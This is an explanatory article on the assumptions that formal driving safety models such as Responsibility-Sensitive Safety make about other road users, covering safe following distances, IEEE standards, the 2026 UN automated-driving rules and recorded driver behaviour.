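# Reasonable worst-case assumptions about other road users in formal driving models

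## What do formal driving models assume about other drivers, and why?

A formal driving model is a set of mathematical rules for driving, with a proof that a car following them avoids a defined class of collisions. Engineers use these models to design and check automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. The best-known model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

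Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted a proof of safety because test mileage accumulates too slowly. Human driving in the United States produces roughly one fatal accident per million hours. They supposed that society would expect a machine to do a thousand times better, and calculated that demonstrating this statistically would take about thirty billion miles of driving. The developer would have to drive those miles again after every change to the planning software.

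Proving that an automated car is safe avoids the mileage that testing requires, but the proof has to assume limits on how other people move. The car being analysed is called the ego vehicle, and anyone else whose behaviour matters to it is an other road user. A model's behaviour envelope is the full set of movements it allows for other road users. The reasonable worst case is the most dangerous behaviour inside that envelope, which is less extreme than the worst that is physically possible. The resulting guarantee is conditional, because the proof rules out a collision only if the other road users stay inside the envelope.

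### The boxed-in car

Shalev-Shwartz et al. call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has no absolutely safe action, because it has nowhere to go if a neighbouring vehicle steers into it. Developers cannot solve the problem by forbidding such positions, since any highway with more than two lanes produces them and a ban would in effect keep the car parked.

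Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, uses the same picture to argue against the ethical principle that an automated car should avoid collisions above all else. A car that followed this principle could never use the middle lane, or any other place where an adjacent driver could turn into it and leave it no escape. Better sensors would not help much, because even if the ego vehicle knew the exact position and speed of every neighbour, the outcome would still depend on what the neighbours did next.

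Tort law addresses the same problem for human drivers through the duty of care, which requires a person to take "reasonable care" when doing things that could harm others. A driver who guarded against the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one mathematical interpretation of this duty. They wanted it to match how people understand the law, to be checkable by proof, and to be useful. They give the example of defining "careful" as never affecting anyone else, which would not be useful. A car changing lanes would have to wait for a gap so large that nobody behind needed to adjust, and in most societies it would block traffic.

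The mathematics is based on five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front; do not cut in recklessly; treat right of way as something others give you; take care where you cannot see; and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes such rules as contracts between road users. Each road user keeps to certain constraints and may assume that all the others do the same. A complete RSS rule therefore needs one argument that the ego vehicle avoids collisions if others behave responsibly, and another that the ego vehicle itself behaves responsibly, so that others can rely on it. Hasuo acknowledges that the argument about responsibility is not strictly a theorem, because nobody has formally defined the five common-sense principles. Most road users are also unaware of the contract. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive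 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) is similarly asymmetric. Its rules apply to every vehicle, but its analysis takes the ego vehicle's perspective because that is the only vehicle under control.

### The safe distance behind another car

The simplest RSS rule concerns one car following another in a single lane. A safe distance is a gap large enough to prevent a collision if others stay inside the behaviour envelope. For this case the envelope is small: the front car may brake suddenly, up to some maximum rate. To find the gap, suppose everything goes as badly as the model allows. The front car brakes as hard as it may. The ego vehicle, which has not yet reacted, happens to be accelerating as hard as it may. After a delay it brakes, and only as hard as it must. The smallest safe gap is then

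$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the ego vehicle at the rear and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The opening two terms give the distance that the ego vehicle covers before it reacts. The next is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's own braking distance, which counts in the ego vehicle's favour because the front car keeps moving while it stops.

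| Parameter | Meaning | Whose behaviour it limits | Value used by Hasuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Response time: the delay before the ego vehicle starts to brake | Ego vehicle | 0.3 s |
| $a$ | Hardest acceleration during the response time | Ego vehicle | 2 m/s² |
| $b_{\text{ego}}$ | Braking that the ego vehicle must at least achieve afterwards | Ego vehicle | 4 m/s² |
| $b_{\text{front}}$ | Hardest braking by the front car that the model allows for | Other driver | 8 m/s² |

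Three of the four parameters constrain the ego vehicle, and its developer can test and enforce them. The fourth, the front car's maximum braking, is an assumption about that car's brakes and tyres and how hard its driver will press the pedal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the car behind cannot know the true value of this parameter.

Authors interpret the parameter for the ego vehicle's own braking differently. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, take it as the least braking the ego vehicle is capable of, while Hasuo takes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The formula is the same either way, but on Hasuo's reading the car can normally brake harder than the formula assumes if something goes wrong, while on the other reading it may not be able to.

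Now put both cars at 25 m/s, which is 90 km/h, and use Hasuo's values. The ego vehicle covers 7.5 m in the response time at its starting speed and another 0.09 m by accelerating. Its speed is then 25.6 m/s, from which it needs 81.92 m to stop. The front car needs 39.06 m to stop. So the safe distance is

$$7.5 + 0.09 + 81.92 - 39.06 \approx 50.4 \text{ m},$$

or about two seconds of driving.

The 50.4 m gap depends heavily on the assumption about the other driver. If the front car could stop dead, the model could not subtract that car's 39 m stopping distance, and the ego vehicle would need 89.5 m. If the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the required gap would be 58.3 m. With only 50.4 m, an ego vehicle that brakes no harder than the planned 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car at roughly 8 m/s, or 28 km/h.

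*SanDRA* (2025), which describes a planner that checks driving decisions made by a language model, formalises the German traffic rule that a driver must be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Its safe-distance formula has the same structure as the RSS formula, except that the ego vehicle holds its speed during the response time. With the values above, it gives 46.6 m, within 4 m of the RSS distance. This is mild evidence that the form of the rule is uncontroversial, although the values used in it are less settled.

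### From a distance to a proof

A safe distance at one moment does not rule out a later collision, so RSS also defines a dangerous situation and a proper response. A situation is dangerous when the distance between two road users is unsafe both lengthwise and sideways. Both distances must be unsafe because two cars can only touch if they are close in both directions. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, for example, have no lengthwise gap but are not in danger while their sideways distance is safe. The proper response is a set of limits on braking or steering, which depend on which distance became unsafe last. If the ego vehicle was following another car and the gap shrank, it must brake lengthwise. If the two cars were side by side and drifted together, they must stop the drift.

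In a proper response, the following car may do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\text{ego}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\text{front}}$.

The proof is by induction over stretches of time. Each stretch begins in a situation that is not dangerous. If the situation never becomes dangerous, there is no collision, since a collision has to pass through a dangerous situation. If the gap falls to the limit, the ego vehicle begins its proper response. The safe distance includes enough room for the response time and a full stop, so the stretch ends without contact, either with the gap safe again or with the ego vehicle at rest, where it waits until the gap is safe. The next stretch then also begins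 in a situation that is not dangerous, and the argument repeats.

The proof relies on an assumption about the other driver at exactly one step, the claim that the gap is large enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved that two cars following these rules in one lane do not collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that if the gap is any shorter, some behaviour within the limits leads to a crash. Any extra margin therefore has to come from the choice of parameters.

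Their proof is correct, but it covers only cases where $b_{\text{ego}}$ is smaller than $b_{\text{front}}$. Koopman and colleagues show that the derivation can fail outside those cases because it compares only where the two cars stop. If the ego vehicle has the better brakes, its computed stopping point can lie behind the front car's even though the two would have collided before stopping. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² behind a truck that can manage only 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero, while Koopman and colleagues' corrected version gives about 0.7 m. The difference is small here, and it arises only if a developer sets the front car's braking limit below the ego vehicle's own braking.

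### Assumptions outside the formula

Maximum braking is the assumption that gets a symbol in the best-known equation. The model needs several more.

One assumption is that the car in front does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a car that slows on a hill and rolls back into the one behind, and another that reverses fast into a parking space. Most people would not simply blame the rear driver in either case. RSS therefore uses a separate definition for cars moving towards each other, in which both must brake. The ego vehicle then depends on the other driver taking action, whereas behind another car it depends only on that driver's restraint. If two cars meet on a narrow road at 15 m/s each, and the response time, acceleration and ego braking from the table apply to both, the safe distance is 70 m. Half of that is room for the other driver to react and stop, so the ego vehicle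 can brake correctly and still be in a crash if the other driver is looking at a phone.

RSS treats sideways movement in the same way. The safe sideways distance allows for both cars accelerating towards each other during the response time, up to a fixed sideways limit. It assumes that both then brake sideways until they stop drifting, and it includes a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. A neighbour breaks these assumptions by swerving harder than the limit, or by drifting gently and never correcting. In the second case, RSS also requires the ego vehicle to make an evasive manoeuvre if a permitted one exists. Strauss and Mitsch's machine-checked proof does not cover sideways movement. They left it to future work because a car can change its sideways direction without the intermediate stop that separates driving forward from reversing.

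At junctions, RSS assumes that drivers will yield. A car on the priority road may drive on normally as long as the car on the side road could still stop before entering. Even with priority, the ego vehicle must brake if another car is already stuck in the junction against a red light and there is enough distance to do so. RSS likewise assumes that a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing will stay on the pavement, so the ego vehicle may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

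Formal models also need assumptions about road users the ego vehicle cannot see. A building at a corner might hide a car travelling at any speed, and a driver who allowed for every possible speed could never pull out. RSS therefore assumes a maximum speed for hidden traffic. It also lets a following car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, the ego vehicle would have to prepare for the leader to swerve aside at the last moment and reveal a stationary car. At 30 m/s, with strong braking of 10 m/s², it would need a gap of 45 m to stop in time, and Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues observe that ordinary highway traffic often keeps much less.

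Some assumptions are about road conditions or outside events rather than drivers. Koopman and colleagues point out that the braking rates are only valid for a certain grip and slope, so ice on a hill can make them wrong even if everyone drives perfectly. Hasuo rules out, for example, a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly. So even people who want to cover "any" behaviour of the front car leave out some physically possible events, because nobody would blame the driver behind.

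### No collisions, or no blame?

Accounts of RSS often conflate two claims. The first is that no collisions occur if every road user complies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and prove it, including for scenes with hidden road users. Hasuo calls a world with zero accidents unrealistic because human drivers may not follow the rules.

The other claim is that a complying car does not cause a collision. This holds however other drivers behave, so it matters most to a manufacturer, who controls only its own cars. The claim is true largely by definition, because Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors define an agent as responsible for an accident if it failed to respond properly. A car that always responds properly is therefore never responsible, whatever happens to it. The mathematics adds that, with no hidden road users, at least one of any two colliding agents must have broken the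 rules, so there is always somebody to hold responsible. Even this fails when vehicles block the view. Suppose the leader swerves, revealing a stationary car, and the ego vehicle hits it. The ego vehicle was allowed to make the assumption it made, and the driver who broke the rules was not in the crash.

Whether "not responsible" should be read as "did not cause" is a question about law and common sense that no proof can settle. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, face this problem when translating "never cause a collision in traffic" into a formal logic. The logic has no definition of "cause", because the word involves liability, so they suggest replacing it with "be in". The result is precise, but it is a requirement that the boxed-in car cannot meet unless the model restricts what neighbouring cars can do. *Using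 online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* keeps the word "cause" and sets a standard of "legal safety", under which the automated car must never cause an accident while other road users may do anything that traffic rules permit.

Even if both claims are true, a complying car can still be in a crash. A passenger in the middle lane may reasonably care more about whether that happens than about who was responsible.

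### Allowing for everything physically possible

Without these assumptions, a model would have to allow for other road users doing anything their vehicles can do. In the formula for safe following distance, this means raising $b_{\text{front}}$, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. As it grows towards infinity, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Weast gives the example of a race car. To guarantee that it would never hit the car in front, anywhere, the ego vehicle would have to follow every car as if that car had the best brakes in the world. Dropping the assumptions therefore reduces permissiveness, which is how freely a vehicle can drive without breaking its own safety constraints.

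*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) puts the main models into one mathematical framework, which makes their assumptions about other drivers easy to compare.

| Model | What it allows the other road user to do | When a state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable sets | Anything the vehicle can physically do | Some pair of movements by the two vehicles leads to a collision |
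| Worst-case game | Anything physically possible, with the aim of colliding | The ego vehicle cannot escape, even with its best effort |
| Safety Force Field | Any of a set of procedures for coming to a stop | Some pair of stopping procedures collides |
| RSS | Braking at a fixed rate, leaving response time aside | The two vehicles collide while braking |
| Constant motion | Keeping its present speed and steering | The two vehicles collide if neither changes anything |

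Forward reachable sets are stricter than the worst-case game, although both allow the other driver every possible movement. The game assumes that the ego vehicle takes evasive action, while the reachable-set method counts an overlap as unsafe even if the ego vehicle would have to steer into it. Both treat the boxed-in car as unsafe most of the time. Leung and her co-authors conclude that the safety of all but the most conservative manoeuvres depends on surrounding road users acting responsibly.

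Set-based prediction, which computes every position another road user could reach under given limits, shows the difference between the two kinds of envelope. In *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the computation starts with everywhere a car could physically go and then removes what the traffic rules forbid, in this case leaving the road or overtaking past a no-passing sign. Cutting the forbidden areas off the map leaves a needlessly large region because it ignores how the car moves. Applying the rules to the movement itself yields a smaller region that still contains every legal behaviour, which gives the ego vehicle a better chance of finding a safe path. But the space this frees up includes the stretch of road where a driver who ignored the no-passing sign would be.

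## What makes a worst case "reasonable"?

Overtaking past a no-passing sign is illegal, but cars can do it and some drivers do. Whether a model should allow for it depends on whether "reasonable" is defined legally, as what a driver may rely on others to do; statistically, as what nearly all observed drivers do; or physically, as what a vehicle is able to do.

| Behaviour of the other driver | Does the law permit it? | Do drivers often do it? | Can the vehicle do it? |
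|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | No | Fairly often | Easily |
| Driving slightly over the speed limit | No | Very often | Easily |
| Braking at 10 m/s² for a child in the road | Yes | Rarely | With good tyres on a dry road |
| Braking at 8 m/s² on ice | Yes, with good reason | Never | No |

A model based on the law alone would leave out drivers who run red lights, while one based on physics would have to allow for such a driver at every green light. Physical limits are sometimes narrower than legal ones, however. On ice, a car that guarded against everything the law permits would be allowing for harder braking than any tyre can deliver.

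### What the law lets a driver expect

German courts have worked out the legal meaning of "reasonable" in some detail through the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*). A road user who obeys the rules may rely on others to obey them too, unless there is a specific reason for doubt. For example, a driver with a green light does not normally have to slow down in case someone on the cross street runs a red light.

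Drivers generally cannot invoke the principle if their own breach of the rules contributed to the danger, or if they could see that the other person was already behaving wrongly. It also does not apply around children, older people or people who need help, near whom the German Road Traffic Regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake. Courts also expect drivers to anticipate common breaches, so whether a driver may rely on others to follow a rule depends partly on how often people break it.

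For following distance, German law hardly relies on trust. The Road Traffic Regulations forbid the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason, but the same paragraph requires the driver behind to leave enough room for a sudden stop. This makes sense because the driver behind often cannot see whether there is a compelling reason, and keeping a longer gap is a fairly small burden, much smaller than slowing down at every green light.

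RSS mixes the meanings in a similar way. It relies on other drivers to yield at junctions, which is a legal expectation, but it also assumes a braking limit that some cars can physically exceed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the duty of care follows social norms, which change over time and which courts clarify case by case. They also want the ego vehicle to compensate for "reasonable mistakes" by other drivers, so their envelope has to include some rule-breaking.

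A fixed limit cannot reproduce the exceptions to the principle of trust. To apply them, an automated car would have to recognise a child on the pavement, or a driver weaving between lanes, and allow for a wider range of behaviour from that person.

### The price of a wider envelope

In the earlier example, two cars were travelling at 90 km/h and the safe distance was 50.4 m. The table shows how that distance and the traffic change as the model allows for harder braking by the front car. The last column assumes that every car in the lane is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap.

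| Hardest braking allowed for | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 50.4 m | 2.0 s | about 1,620 |
| 10 m/s² | 58.3 m | 2.3 s | about 1,420 |
| Instant stop | 89.5 m | 3.6 s | about 950 |

Allowing for the front car to brake at 10 m/s² adds about 8 m to the following gap and cuts the lane's capacity by about an eighth. This covers roughly the hardest braking that an ordinary car with good tyres can manage on dry asphalt. Allowing for an instant stop adds another 31 m and leaves capacity about 40% below its original level. The extra distance mainly protects against the front car hitting something solid, which is much rarer. Other drivers are also more likely to move into long gaps, and the ego vehicle then has to drop back again.

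The distances that regulators set have similar side effects. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) observe in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* that international rules for automated driving focus on safety and only marginally on traffic efficiency, but inevitably affect traffic flow. Their example is the critical distance that UN Regulation 157 sets for automated lane changes.

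The ego vehicle can also avoid a collision by braking harder than the 4 m/s² assumed in the 50.4 m figure. From that distance, braking at about 4.4 m/s² would be enough if the front car braked at 10 m/s², and about 7.6 m/s² would be enough if it stopped instantly. If 4 m/s² is only a comfort limit, much of the extra distance in the table allows for gentler stops.

### Who should set the limits?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of assumptions as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes the model sounder, because real drivers break the assumption less often, but it also requires longer gaps. They argue that regulators should set the values, since these define what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. They would allow different values for robotic cars, which usually react faster than people, and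 for wet or icy roads.

Another reason not to let manufacturers choose these values is that RSS also uses them to assign blame. A company that set its own limit for the front car's braking would therefore be deciding when its cars were to blame. It would also face commercial pressure to choose narrower assumptions, because they let a car drive faster and closer to others.

Even with official approval, the phrase "worst case" would be misleading. A limit chosen because nearly all drivers stay within it is a percentile, but most people will take the phrase to mean that nothing worse happens. Suppose a limit covers 99.9% of hard-braking events, and each car in a fleet of 10,000 meets one such event a week. The assumption would then fail about ten times a week across the fleet, even if every car followed its rules perfectly. Most of these failures would probably end without a crash because of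 spare braking capacity and luck, but the proof covers none of them.

This objection is to the label, not the mathematics, but the label matters when a company tells passengers or a court that its car can handle the worst case. Publishing each limit with an estimate of how often drivers exceed it would largely answer the objection and give regulators figures to compare.

### What the IEEE standards settle

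In April 2022, the engineering body IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022). It defines the minimum set of assumptions that developers of safety models must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios. The standard leaves the numerical values of these assumptions open.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies four scenarios from the standard to recorded traffic. In each scenario, a quantity is relevant to safety if it could bring the other road user closer to the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the only relevant quantity is the front car's maximum braking. When it drives alongside another road user, five quantities are relevant, including sideways speed, sideways acceleration and drift within the lane. A pedestrian or cyclist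 who crosses the road away from a crosswalk can come closer in many ways, so that scenario needs nine limits.

Certad and colleagues write that reasonably foreseeable behaviour must be "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition combines the physical and statistical meanings of "reasonable" and leaves out the legal one. Running a red light easily meets the definition, so a developer who relied on the principle of trust to exclude red-light runners would be using a narrower idea of foreseeability.

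The standard does not set numerical values for its assumptions. It requires a developer to assume a maximum for the front car's braking, but does not specify whether that should be 6, 8 or 10 m/s². According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard also does not cover errors in perception and prediction and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios", so a car that uses excellent assumptions about cyclists could still fail to detect one.

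A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, addresses the missing numbers. This recommended practice, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), gives developers methods for identifying which scenarios and road users matter, choosing values for the assumptions, and updating them as a situation unfolds. The exceptions to the principle of trust would require such updates, since a driver who starts to weave can no longer be trusted. The document also describes how to check the chosen values by analysing the safety model's resulting behaviour against the performance objectives of interest, so two developers with different objectives could both follow it and arrive at different limits.

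IEEE has also approved an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which its working group lists as awaiting publication. The amendment's scope centres on the same minimum set of assumptions and has the same exclusions. The main difference in wording is that the 2022 scope describes the list of common model attributes and the methods for checking a model as informative, meaning not binding, while the amendment's scope does not.

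### Limits taken from recorded traffic

Certad and colleagues took actual values from drone recordings of the university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for the four scenarios around it, and stored how the other road users moved. The researchers used the largest value in each category as the limit.

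In 328 cases, the hardest braking by a car being followed was 2.01 m/s², a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the example above. At 50 km/h, with the other values from that example, assuming 8 m/s² gives a safe distance of 18.5 m. With 2.01 m/s², the RSS formula gives zero, or about half a metre after correcting the flaw that Koopman and colleagues found in it. At that distance, if the front car braked at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit it a third of a second later, having barely begun to brake.

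The problem is treating the largest recorded value as the largest foreseeable one, not the measurements themselves. Drivers on a campus road rarely need to brake hard, so three hours of footage contain no emergency stop. Another three hours of the same traffic would have about an even chance of producing a higher maximum. Certad and colleagues had only three cases of pedestrians walking ahead of a car in the road, so the next such pedestrian has a one in four chance of exceeding the recorded maximum. They warn that a limit based on these cases may not be representative.

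Some of the other limits look too low. Among 73 cyclists and 92 motorcyclists near a passing car, the highest sideways speed towards it was 0.0 m/s, which taken literally means that they never swerve towards it. Cyclists' hardest braking was 2.5 m/s² when a car followed them but 4.5 m/s² when they crossed the road, so a limit from one scenario would be badly wrong in the other. A maximum can also be too high, because a single outlier can set it. The highest recorded speed for crossing pedestrians was 8.2 m/s (30 km/h), which could be a sprinting student or a tracking error.

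The minimum values have a different weakness. When another car drives behind the ego vehicle, the model needs a minimum value for how hard that car will brake, and the lowest value in the recordings was 0.0001 m/s². A car braking that gently from 50 km/h would take more than a day and a half to stop. The figure probably comes from drivers who had no need to brake, and it can't be used to estimate how hard they brake when they must.

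More data from more places would fix some of this, and Certad and colleagues were working on roundabouts, intersections and motorways. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. The behaviour that matters at that rate is so rare that thousands of hours of ordinary traffic may not include it, so choosing a limit will always involve extrapolation and judgement.

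### The UN regulations of 2026

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with largely the same content: a global technical regulation, which each country decides whether to bring into national law, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a formal United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

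Older rules tied a car's duties directly to foreseeability. Guidelines from the European Commission said that an automated vehicle must not cause accidents that are foreseeable and preventable, and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses much the same test. As first adopted in 2020, Regulation 157 also turned the test into numbers. The system had to avoid hitting a leading car that braked as hard as it could, provided that nobody had just cut into the gap. For a car cutting in at a lower speed, one condition for an avoidable collision was that the time to collision, as the car entered the lane, was more than

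$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. If the other car was 10 m/s slower, the limit came to about 1.2 seconds, or 12 m. This is close to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked regulators to do. It uses the physical meaning of "reasonable" for braking and draws a negotiated line for cutting in.

The 2026 rules take another approach. The draft from the start of the year required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", with no mention of whether they were foreseeable or preventable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this absolute rule ignores stopping distances and unpredictable behaviour by other road users, and wanted a standard of unreasonable risk instead. The drafting group reported only minor amendments between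 January and its spring meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Without the older qualification, much depends on the meaning of "cause". The UN is preparing guidance to explain such terms, and proposals for it bring the qualification back in another form. One would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision during approval testing and, if the automated system played a role, to show what they had changed. Another, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises, notes that the automated car does not cause some collisions and that others are unavoidable, as when a road user suddenly appears in its path. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

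The rules also require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver presumably expects some misbehaviour from others, so assumptions about other road users would enter here. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the concept. The proposal would allow for national differences and would not presume any method better than another. Carmakers complain that the standard has no objective measure. Consumer Reports (2026), which campaigns for stricter safety rules, makes nearly the same complaint, so the standard is probably too vague to check.

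The draft does not fill this gap with numerical limits on other people's behaviour. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable). They will therefore choose their own limits for other people's behaviour and defend them to an authority. For testing with other road users, a European Commission proposal for the guidance calls for a sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviour and encourages manufacturers to justify their sample sizes, so a sample of three hours on one campus would be hard to defend.

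Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

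Excessive caution can also break the rules, because the draft requires the system to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on this requirement, which would allow an automated car to join a motorway from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers then have to adjust their speed. This agrees with RSS, under which a careful car can still affect other road users. The guidance does not specify how much disruption is unreasonable. A manufacturer that chose the 89.5 m gap, to be safe against every possible stop, would have to persuade the authority that holding up the lane was reasonable.

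## How often do real drivers exceed the assumed limits?

Drivers often break traffic rules, but many violations do not affect the ego vehicle's safety proof. A tailgating driver may hit the ego vehicle from behind, but the ego vehicle's safe distance to the car ahead does not depend on that driver. Running a red light does invalidate the proof, because the ego vehicle entered the junction on the assumption that others would yield. Lawful driving can also invalidate it, as when a driver brakes unusually hard to avoid a child.

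| Behaviour of the other driver | Does it break a traffic rule? | Does it break an assumption the ego vehicle relies on? |
|---|---|---|
| Following the ego vehicle too closely | Yes | Not the assumption about the car ahead |
| Speeding in plain view | Yes | Usually not, because the safe distance uses the measured speed |
| Speeding towards a blind corner | Yes | Yes, above the maximum speed assumed for hidden traffic |
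| Driving drunk but steadily | Yes | No |
| Braking at 10 m/s² for a child | No | Yes, if the assumed limit is 8 m/s² |
| Moving in just ahead of the ego vehicle | Usually | Yes |
| Running a red light | Yes | Yes |

A tailgater's position also matters. If the car ahead of the ego vehicle is tailgating and hits the next car, it stops far more abruptly than its brakes would allow.

Close cut-ins are probably the most common behaviour that violates the proof's assumptions, occurring up to several times an hour. Braking harder than 8 m/s² is much rarer, but estimates of its rate from a single set of recordings differ by a factor of more than 100. The recordings described below give no reliable rate for red-light running or wrong-way driving.

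### Following distance and speed

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) measures how closely drivers follow two traffic rules. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the driverless-car company Waymo recorded with its cars in six American cities. The dataset contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each.

The study scored following distance using the American three-second rule. A driver's score is the gap to the car ahead divided by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds. At 90 km/h that distance is 75 m, so a driver 60 m behind another car scores 0.8. A driver with nobody within the three-second distance scores 1. The study excluded vehicles slower than 5 km/h, which are mostly parked or queuing.

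Across about 14.3 million data points, the overall score was 0.867. Just over half of drivers complied strictly, almost 80% scored at least 0.75, and very few scored below 0.4. These figures slightly overstate compliance, because anyone on an empty road counts as fully compliant. But the three-second rule is stricter than RSS with the values used earlier. A driver keeping the RSS distance of 50.4 m at 90 km/h would score only 0.67, and one keeping the required 18.5 m at 50 km/h would score 0.44. Those distances assume a response time of 0.3 seconds. With a response time of one second, which is closer to human performance, the score needed at 50 km/h rises to about 0.83. The study therefore can't show how many drivers keep an RSS distance.

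The number of drivers with scores close to zero was slightly higher than the trend suggested. Bogdoll and colleagues investigated and found perception errors in the dataset, mostly overlapping detections that placed two vehicles in the same space. They did not correct these errors, so their results include some extreme tailgating that did not happen.

Drivers kept to speed limits more closely. The score is the limit divided by the driver's speed, again capped at 1, and it averaged 0.967 over 4.4 million data points. More than 60% complied strictly, and scores below 0.75 were rare. A score of 0.75 means driving a third over the limit, although Bogdoll and colleagues take these results to mean that drivers usually stay within 25% of it.

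Close following is also routine on German motorways. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, searched highD, a collection of drone recordings, for cars that came closer together than RSS allows. They chose the RSS values to roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. They found 99,656 pairs of cars that were too close at some point. This is a count, not a rate, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the car ahead keeps its own safe distance.

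### Hard braking

The most useful figures on braking come from de Gelder and Op den Camp's *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). They propose choosing an acceptable frequency, such as once in 100 hours of driving, and calling any more common behaviour reasonably foreseeable. They tested this on 63 hours of data from a car with radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove the car six times around a 50 km route of urban roads, rural roads and highways.

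The car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. De Gelder and Op den Camp took the hardest tenth of these events and fitted a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. The fitted curve gives the number of times an hour that the car ahead brakes harder than $x$:

$$R(x) = 20.6 \times 0.1 \times \left(1 + 0.051\,\frac{x - 1.18}{0.36}\right)^{-1/0.051}$$

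Here $x$ is the average braking over the whole manoeuvre, in m/s². About two events an hour exceed 1.18 m/s², and the bracketed term is the share of those that also exceed $x$. By this curve, average braking exceeds 2.34 m/s² once in 10 hours and 3.36 m/s² once in 100 hours. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the recordings last only 63 hours.

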